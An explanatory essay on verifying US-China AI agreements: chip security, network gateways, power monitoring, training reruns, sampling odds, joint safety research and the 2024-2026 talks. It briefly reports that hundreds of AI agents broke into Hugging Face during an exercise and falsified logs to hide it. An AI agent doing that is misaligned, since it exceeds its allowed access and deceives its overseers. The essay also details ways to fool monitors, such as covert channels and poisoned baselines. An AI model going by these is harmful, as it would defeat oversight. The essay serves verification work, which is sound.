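Once inspectors know where a country's AI chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. The owner could prove this by showing them its models, code and data, but those are what it most wants to keep from a rival.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six "layers", or ways to check a data centre without that kind of access. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. The owner first declares what its chips have done, using technology that keeps the details confidential. Inspectors then check that the chips did this work, that the work followed the rules, and that the chips had no time for anything else.

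| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data inside the chip | Nobody has tampered with the chip | A design flaw lets the owner forge or delete records |
| Network taps | Data moving between machines | Inspectors have found every connection | The owner hides messages in ordinary traffic |
| Power and other sensors | Electricity use, heat and similar signals | Inspectors know what the declared work should look like | The owner disguises the work or does it faster than expected |
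| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Some staff know enough and can speak safely | The secret team is small and loyal |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Groups find it hard to lie consistently | Staff rehearse their answers or know nothing |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepts pick up | Agencies can get in without the owner's help | The owner's security is good, or other countries cannot check the evidence |

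Whistleblowers, interviews and spies would work much as they do in a search for hidden sites. The other three layers depend on equipment, most of which engineers have yet to build or test against a determined opponent.

### Security features inside the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. The two sides could approve software that logs every large job and signs a certificate stating which code and data produced which model. The chip could also count the certificates, which would show whether any were missing from those the owner presented.

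A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. Inspectors could use it to test a rival's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to its owner. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Such tests are one of the few ways to look for withheld results, although Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

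Features built into the chips give inspectors their closest view of the work, but the inspected country may have designed or made those chips. Even chips from companies with no wish to cheat have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 weaknesses in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

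### Recording network traffic

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. One such device, a network tap, records data passing between machines. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but these connections are proprietary and can carry terabytes every second. Connections between servers carry roughly a tenth as much, but a tap there would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample.

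Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put the tap at the edge of the site instead, where much less data passes. Their design, which they have not yet built, works like this:

1. Every connection between the chips and the outside world goes through a gateway.
2. The gateway replaces arbitrary numbers in each packet's header, where the owner could hide a message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no signal.
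3. The gateway computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive the fingerprints and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers. Optical splitters give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that only fingerprints leave. To replace the header numbers, each side's machine commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If one side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send messages.

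The gateway makes it hard to remove a secretly trained model from the building, but does not stop the training. The owner could also smuggle out a short message by faking hardware failures and using the point at which each answer breaks off as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips has about 96 real failures a day, enough to hide roughly 1,000 bits, or one text message. That is too little to carry a model, but it might give a government the answer to an important question.

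Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction for sites that are only supposed to run finished models. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A group producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per chip each second might need 50 megabytes a second for its answers. If the owner tried to train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups, each group might have to share 200 gigabytes of adjustments after every training step, which would take more than an hour at that speed. Inspectors would not need access to the code. The limit would be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

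### Measuring power

Power sensors can help inspectors work out whether a site had time for undeclared work, but an owner can hide spare time by running its chips more efficiently than inspectors assume. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and its owner declares enough work to fill 30 days at 40% of the chips' top speed. If the owner's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the declared work takes only 24 days. In the other six, the chips could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

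Inspectors could assume a higher speed from the start, but then an honest owner with less skilled engineers would appear to have unexplained time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such owners improve and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested that idea on one Nvidia H200 chip. He clamped a probe to its supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran it or sat idle. He then fitted a program to the permitted activities alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the model's ordinary answers, usually within about three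 seconds.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. Inspectors might respond only when many chips raised alarms together, but Kimpson did not test chips in groups.

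The owner could also corrupt the recordings from which the program learns what is normal. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one of the disguised runs. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the program still caught more than 99% of it. Inspectors therefore need to watch the original recordings being made and later test the monitor with carefully disguised training of their own.

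Earlier experiments used examples of training to teach programs to recognise it. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training with 97% accuracy, but detection fell to between 48% and 88% when they disguised a light form of training, which changes only a small part of a model, by diluting it. A second test, which looked for each update to the model, raised detection to at least 98%. Kimpson's own experiment did not include this disguise.

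A whole site is harder to monitor than one chip, because thousands of machines share its power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the rise and fall in power use, roughly every one or two seconds, that occurs during training. Their method detected hidden training in simulated power data, but they did not test it on a real data centre. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers derive an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place, given a recording of power use. That limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work.

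### Declared records and reruns

Much of this approach comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chips would securely log some of the values they were using, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then sample the chips and compare their logs with the developers' records.

The record of a training run includes the code, the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Inspectors could first collect fingerprints of the whole record, so that the owner could not change it later. They would then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. A secure computer would repeat the declared training from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and check whether the result matched the later one.

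The inspectors would supply and guard this computer, while the owner would control what left the building. Only a result such as "match" or "no match" would come out, much as an information barrier hides the details of a warhead. If a run had 10,000 segments and the inspectors repeated 300, they would need 3% of the original computing. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below the estimate for GPT-4's training. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computing needed to repeat each segment, but the owner would have to store more checkpoints.

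A dishonest owner could try to forge a record that passes these checks without having done the declared training. For example, the training code might copy finished weights hidden in the data instead of learning from the data. Inspectors could make this harder by checking the structure of the code and requiring random starting weights and a random order of data. They could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences, and a random order of data is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

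### Why identical runs can give different results

Even an honest owner may fail to reproduce its own results exactly, because chips round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

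An AI chip splits large sums among many small processors, and the order in which it adds the numbers can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it handles together. A different order usually changes the result only slightly. But occasionally that changes which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses, and the rest of its answer then differs too.

One solution is to do the calculations in the same order every time. With the same hardware, software and grouping of requests, many existing systems can already reproduce their answers exactly. The owner therefore has to record these details, along with the random numbers the model used. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that gives identical results however the system groups its requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya and colleagues take this as evidence that exact repetition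 is practical for large commercial models.

Inspectors could instead accept small differences. Baker and colleagues point to training experiments in which the differences caused by hardware were small compared with signs of cheating. But any tolerance lets the owner hide information, for example by choosing between two words that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one checking method leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second and the owner controlled every answer, the owner could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

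Repeating a computation exactly brings back the problem of trust, because inspectors may need the same type of chip as the owner, including any back doors its maker put in it. They could imitate the chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this might take about 10,000 times as much computing. Inspectors could do this only for very small samples.

### How many samples are enough

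Suppose 1% of a site's chips took part in a violation, and examining any one of them would reveal it. Each random pick has a 99% chance of missing those chips. With 300 independent picks, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951

or about 95%. This depends on the share of chips involved, and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000, enough to carry out a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. To catch a violation involving only 0.1% with similar confidence, inspectors need about ten times as many samples. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which would detect that share of false records 96% of the time.

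Real samples may not be independent. Chips in one training run usually sit close together, and inspectors may find it convenient to examine whole servers of eight. If the forbidden work fills 1% of the servers, checking 38 servers covers 304 chips but gives inspectors only 38 separate chances to find it, and the probability of detection falls to about 32%. An owner could also move the work after seeing where the inspectors go first. Inspectors should therefore choose chips individually and secretly, and rely on logs that cover past weeks as well as the visit itself.

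The other assumption is that a sampled chip always reveals the violation. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 samples is 78%. Taking more samples would make up for that, but not for a flaw shared by all the monitoring devices. If there is a 10% chance that the owner has found a way to deceive every device, the overall chance of detection cannot exceed 90%.

Random reruns can miss a deception in which an owner joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. Every piece would be genuine, so only the joins would fail the test. If there is one join among 10,000 segments, 300 reruns have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every segment automatically with methods that take little compute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

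### How the layers support each other

Rerunning declared work can confirm that it is genuine, but cannot detect work missing from the record. Power measurements can show that the chips were busy for longer than the declared work required. An owner might evade both checks by exploiting a flaw in a sensor, but it would need people to find the flaw and tamper with the equipment, and one of them might reveal the scheme.

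If three layers each missed 30% of violations independently, all three together would miss only 2.7%. In practice they would share some weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors may both send their data to the same secure computer for analysis, and an owner who compromised that computer would defeat both. Sensors and chip features from the same supplier could have the same back door.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a government that wants to cheat will choose the easiest way to do it. If inspectors would catch 97% of violations at declared sites but only 40% of hidden sites, the government would build a hidden site. Better monitoring of declared sites would then mostly move the cheating elsewhere, although it would still force the government to obtain separate chips and electricity.

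### Readiness and cost

The methods that rely on people are closest to being ready for use. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on a long list of problems. Accurate power measurements might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

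Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one useful device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Its secure processor could save copies of a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip communicates with. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could demonstrate their gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

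The published tests of 2026 therefore cover some important components but are far from a working system. Funding has been small compared with the cost of the chips. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the type of device that Scher and Thiergart describe, and another $2 million to $10 million expected from a 2025 programme for related hardware.

### Designing the devices together

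As with the radiation detectors for warheads, neither side would trust a device that the other had built alone. If American engineers designed the power sensors, Chinese officials would have to install thousands of them beside their most valuable models, and might fear that the United States could use them to shut down the chips. If Chinese engineers designed the sensors, American officials might suspect that they had been made to miss Chinese training runs.

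Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple design, examine it openly, take apart randomly chosen copies and perhaps develop it together. Inspection after manufacture is probably not enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of ways to check how a chip was designed and made, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Engineers who have worked on a device from the start can ask why it needs each part and remove any that nobody can justify.

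Cankaya and colleagues' gateway reduces the need for the two countries to trust each other, because each can supply and watch its own components. They would still have to agree on how to connect the components, which messages to allow and how to respond to an alarm. They would also learn more from attacking the gateway together than from reading each other's assurances.

One objection to joint design is that it shows each country where the device is weak. An engineer who knew how Kimpson's program sets its alarm level, for example, could work out how much training to slip into the recordings. Baker and colleagues accept that openness can help cheats, and suggest keeping some details secret.

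I think the objection is weaker for hardware than it first appears.

The host will have thousands of the monitors on its premises and will insist on taking some apart, so keeping their design secret would hide a flaw only for a while. It is more useful for inspectors to keep secret what they can change from week to week, such as which chips they will sample and which disguised training runs they will use to test the monitors.

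A harder problem is that a partner who finds a flaw may not report it. Using the same device in both countries helps, because a government that hides a flaw also leaves its rival free to exploit it. A government that mainly fears its rival's cheating would want the flaw repaired, but one that plans to cheat would keep quiet. So each country would still need its own secret team trying to break the device.

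Some of this work would reveal sensitive technology as well as weaknesses in the monitoring. American companies might have to show Chinese engineers designs that Washington wants to protect in order to develop security features inside chips. Power sensors and network gateways are safer subjects. Kimpson used a commercial probe and published his data, and DeepSeek has already released software that would make reruns easier. Helping a partner use its chips more efficiently would transfer some capability. Baker and colleagues expect the gain to be limited because developers already commonly reach around half of the theoretical maximum in training.

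The two countries could start with very little equipment. Cankaya and colleagues say a representative demonstration could consist of one server running a model, one gateway and one server for checking. American and Chinese teams could take turns trying to smuggle data past the gateway, using a published model that neither government needs to protect.

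## AI safety research that rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers could take on many safety projects together, and trying to smuggle data past a gateway is one of the less risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four kinds of research by the harm that sharing them might do.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

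They describe four risks:

1. "Developments in AI safety could advance the global capabilities frontier." A state that wants the most powerful models for itself would lose out if joint research improved everyone's.
2. "Cooperation could differentially advance a rival's strategic AI capabilities." The leading state could lose part of its lead, either through the results or through what its partner learns along the way.
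3. "Cooperation could expose sensitive information regarding nationally strategic technology." For example, researchers who want to estimate how badly AI could damage a country's computer networks may need to know those networks in detail.
4. "Cooperation on AI safety may present opportunities for motivated actors to cause harm." A partner could hide a back door in shared software or misuse shared computers.

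Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and research software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Their reasoning comes down to this:

| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chances to do harm |
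|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, since it mostly confirms existing claims | Avoidable if the checks reveal nothing new about a model | Chip designs, data centre security | Back doors that make a cheat look honest |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing methods | Minimal where both sides know the methods | Little, outside national security | A state can bend standards in its favour |
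| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools also help build better models | Possible, though partners may notice on a shared system | Details of national infrastructure | Misuse of computers, tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, if developers chase high scores | Ways to get more out of a model | High for subjects such as cyberattacks | Depends on access to models and test systems |

Verification is well suited to sharing because it checks claims that somebody has already made. A method for proving how much computing a training run used, for example, does not improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, is an exception because it might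 uncover properties of a model that its developers did not know about, though existing methods cannot handle language models.

Protocols suit joint work because the partners write down what both already know. For example, they could agree on how to test a device that protects model weights without showing each other how their own companies protect theirs. They could also agree on what counts as an AI incident. This became more practical in October 2026, when an American government task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

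Governments can still use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that international trade rules have given Chinese actors cover to hold foreign companies to standards that those actors had largely written, though they consider this an exception. In the United States, the standards agency NIST (2026) says its AI centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions about testing.

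Bucknall and colleagues rank these areas by risk and leave the specific benefits for later work, so the safest subject could also be the least useful. They count both joint work and separate work toward a shared goal as cooperation. Two delegations could agree on a protocol without entering each other's laboratories, which makes work on protocols safe but gives them little chance to learn about secret projects. Of the two low-risk areas, verification is the one that could produce tools for detecting such projects.

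One proposal is an international computing cluster for safety research, where partners could more easily notice a rival's progress towards dangerous capabilities. But a state with a secret project would presumably run it elsewhere. The cluster would be more useful as a place to test monitoring equipment on real training runs that neither government needed to hide.

### A monitoring device and a biological weapons test

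American and Chinese engineers could, for example, build a tamper-evident power monitor, a sensor in a case that shows whether anyone has opened it. They would agree on a list of parts and build twenty copies. Glitter varnish makes a cheap seal, because the flakes settle in a random pattern that inspectors can photograph and that is hard to reproduce. Each team would then spend a month trying to open the case without leaving a trace, or to feed the sensor false readings. They would publish the attacks that worked and change the design.

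Nothing in this work makes a model more capable. The engineers need to know the voltage and dimensions of a server rack, which they can learn from an ordinary server running a published model. Each country could use the seals to protect its own secrets, but that would hardly threaten the other. Data centre visits would reveal more, so the engineers should do as much testing as possible elsewhere. The serious remaining risk is that one team hides a back door or keeps quiet about a flaw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

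Now suppose the same two countries want to know whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A joint test might work like this:

1. Specialists identify the steps at which a beginner would usually fail.
2. Volunteers attempt harmless substitutes for those steps. Half have the model's help and half have only the internet.
3. The testers try to get the best possible help out of the model. They improve the prompts, give it tools and use a version without the safeguards that would make it refuse.
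4. They compare the two groups' success rates.

If 20 of 50 volunteers succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it, the measured increase in the success rate is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the true increase could be between about 2 and 38 points.

The volunteers may do nothing dangerous, but the specialists' list describes the hardest parts of making a weapon and shows how much each country's defence scientists know about them. The third step produces a model that answers dangerous questions, along with instructions for getting good answers. A weapons programme can learn from the result which model to use and where it helps. Bucknall and colleagues add that a test with a numerical score can guide someone trying to build a model with the dangerous ability.

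The partners also could not be sure who they were working with. A biologist who joined the test for defensive reasons might have colleagues with offensive aims, as in the supposedly civilian Biopreparat.

The two countries could safely share part of the work. Statisticians could use experiments with baker's yeast to agree on how many volunteers a study needs and how to handle those who drop out. Each country would then test its own models on the dangerous tasks and report only whether they had crossed an agreed threshold. That would protect the details, but neither country would know whether the other had tested its best model or tried hard enough to get dangerous answers from it. Using confidential computing to run the tests could help, but only if both countries were willing to submit their models.

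Even friendly institutes are cautious about what they share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators state their aims and methods openly but withhold sensitive biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber data, and what they learn about bypassing safeguards.

### When safety research makes models more useful

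Biological tests are an obvious case of dual-use research, but ordinary work on making models behave has the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second would rate highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to do what its user asks.

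Developers can't easily make an AI system safer without also making it more useful. For example, a military planning system that ignores its orders is dangerous to everyone and of little use to its owner, and getting it to follow orders would solve both problems.

A government may still want its rival to have the improvement. Bucknall and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Better locks made Soviet weapons more reliable, but they also made an accidental war less likely. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Chinese scientists who asked for similar help in the 1990s never got it. If AI safety follows the same course, rivals will find it easier to share control methods while those methods are still fairly simple.

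Testing raises a related problem, because evaluators have to learn how to get the best performance from a model to judge how dangerous it is. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators found this instruction useful, and some developers now build it into their reasoning models.

An international test in November 2024 shows how much such techniques can matter. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean government institutes gave one model the same reading test. When the British team used basic instructions, the model scored 73.3. When the American team told the model to reason in steps and spent more time refining detailed instructions, its score was 82.7. The gain of more than nine points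 came from the way the testers used the model. Such a gap is only a technical nuisance on a reading test, but if the test measured weapons knowledge, a government might want to keep the better instructions secret.

### Does it matter if the research is already public?

Defenders of joint research can reply that a Chinese laboratory doesn't need an American partner to learn any of this. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human preferences in 2017, and step-by-step prompting has been public since 2022. Anyone can download Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean software for testing models. Officials assessing the risk of a joint project should count only what the partner would learn beyond what is already public.

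This reply works well for established methods, and American officials would gain little by forbidding their researchers to discuss a paper that Chinese students already study. It works less well for practical knowledge that never reaches a paper. The same November 2024 exercise offers some evidence. The three institutes tested a public model on a published set of school mathematics problems, and their results still differed by more than five percentage points. They shared code and records, met weekly and eventually traced the differences to how their programs read the answers and limited their length. The joint work gave Singapore's team knowledge that the published test had not, and its score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

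Sharing only public knowledge also does little to deter cheating, because an expelled partner could still read the papers and would lose very little. A joint programme with valuable unpublished work would be a better deterrent, but more could leak from it.

Verification tools partly avoid this conflict. If two countries are jointly developing a monitor that neither trusts yet, each needs the other to keep participating for the monitor to become acceptable to both, even if the full design is public. A government therefore has something to lose by leaving the project, but only if it expects to benefit from an agreement.

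### Joint tests by government institutes

The November 2024 test was the first of several run by a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, its members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

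*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third. Neither the United States nor China appears on the published list of participants for either exercise.

| Exercise | Named participants | Models | Subject |
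|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine | Anonymous models, some open and some closed | Agents handling private data, fraud and cyber tasks |

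In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English, usually by no more than about 10 to 15%. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, and Australia ran its own check of the Mandarin results. Chinese evaluators would have been obvious partners for this work, and the subject was hardly sensitive.

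The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. For example, an agent might have to post a file of messages and notice that one contained a password. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of two agents behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, while the best results in earlier tests of conversation were around 99%. The institutes also tried using other models to judge the agents, but the models' ratings differed from those of human evaluators on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. Singapore AISI (2026) describes a later joint test by Singapore and South Korea of how agents leak data in routine use.

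These exercises served their stated purpose of helping the institutes compare methods, but they provide little evidence about frontier AI development. Developers had already released every model used in the first two exercises. The models in the third were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how advanced its closed model was. A state hiding a powerful system would have had no reason to enter it in these exercises.

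The United States and Britain have worked more closely with frontier models. Their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. A month earlier, they had shared results from testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes those tests as "separate but complementary".

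Even close allies can lose this kind of access. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, reportedly after a British minister lobbied against it. Since the United States hesitated to let Britain test unreleased models, it is unlikely to let China do so soon.

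### Joint work with Chinese researchers

Chinese scientists have taken part in less formal efforts. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. They included people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published in May, lists priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies subjects on which competitors might have reason to cooperate.

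The document shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on what needs study, which is useful when governments choose a first project. The participants didn't test any models or start a joint laboratory, and the document doesn't commit any government to fund the work or open a data centre.

In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition that includes researchers from Tsinghua University, whereas Britain's institute is a single government body with its own testing staff. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to invite, but it was designed partly to represent China abroad and may know little about the country's most secret work. Its members could probably help develop protocols and monitoring tools, though they might have no authority to offer access to a Chinese company's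 unreleased model, let alone a military one.

Ordinary academic collaboration has a longer record. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Chinese researchers overtook British researchers in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors, and remained so in later years with complete data. But American researchers did most of their safety work without foreign co-authors.

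Those figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they mostly describe the period before ChatGPT made AI a central issue between the two governments. They also count papers without showing whether the co-authors shared a laboratory or only exchanged a few emails about a published model. The trend is good evidence that cooperation is possible, but it gives little reason to think either country would learn of the other's secret projects.

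Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, shows how hard it is to say who benefits from such work. Its first head later started a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper models. Bucknall and colleagues note that investments of this kind helped both the Chinese industry and the rest of the world. American companies and their competitors both gained a method that they might otherwise have waited longer for.

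### When scientists stop publishing

In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response in the American journals, and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

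Flerov was right, and he had used only what he found in a library. But he could not tell from the missing papers where the work was being done or how far it had got. American physicists had begun withholding papers voluntarily in 1940, before their government had seriously committed to building a bomb, so the first missing papers reflected caution more than a large weapons project. Soviet spies had also reported on British atomic research before Flerov wrote his letter, which was probably not decisive when Moscow resumed uranium work later in 1942.

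The inference worked because physicists normally published. Their silence was strong evidence of a secret project if nothing else was likely to make so many of them stop at once. AI companies withhold results for other reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or the computing power used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. If American researchers stopped publishing today, a Chinese analyst might reasonably assume that they had joined a company.

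An invented example shows how much commercial secrecy weakens silence as a sign of a secret programme. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and that such a programme would make a leading research group go quiet 80% of the time. If groups without secret programmes go quiet only 5% of the time, silence raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to 80%. If commercial secrecy raises that 5% to 60%, the same silence raises the estimate only to 25%.

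Open research can still give analysts useful leads. Several specialists in one subject might leave different universities within a few months, or a paper might describe experiments that needed more computing than its authors' institution had declared.

Joint research could make it easier to notice when researchers go quiet, because it would establish what is normal. If the same forty people met every six months and agreed to publish their work, a partner would notice when eight of the best stopped coming and could ask why, which Flerov could not. But a state that planned ahead would keep its most important researchers out of the programme from the start, or let them attend while others did the secret work. It could also keep publishing minor results under the names of people who had moved to a secret project. AI makes this easier, since a model that can write hundreds of mathematical manuscripts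 could presumably write minor papers for a few researchers.

A colleague might also be missing because they are ill or have taken a better-paid job. If a government treated every absence as proof of a secret programme, it could start its own in response to one that didn't exist. The partners would need an agreed way to ask where someone had gone and a way to check the answer.

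## The American-Chinese government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious accidents, but they had not announced any joint research. If one government noticed that the other's best scientists had stopped coming to meetings, it could use the talks to ask why, but the two countries had announced no way to check the answer.

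### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

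Xiao Qian, a security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that more than two years passed after Geneva without another official meeting on AI. Xiao reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026. The agreement was not a prominent result of the visit. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists what the American government announced afterwards, including sales of aircraft, beef and poultry, and does not mention AI.

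After an accident in July, the two governments had a more urgent subject to discuss. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by the American broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

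Trade negotiators held the next talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss tariffs and other economic matters. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions at the end that they also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

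Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's summary of it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", meet next by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's Foreign Ministry announced the same points. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

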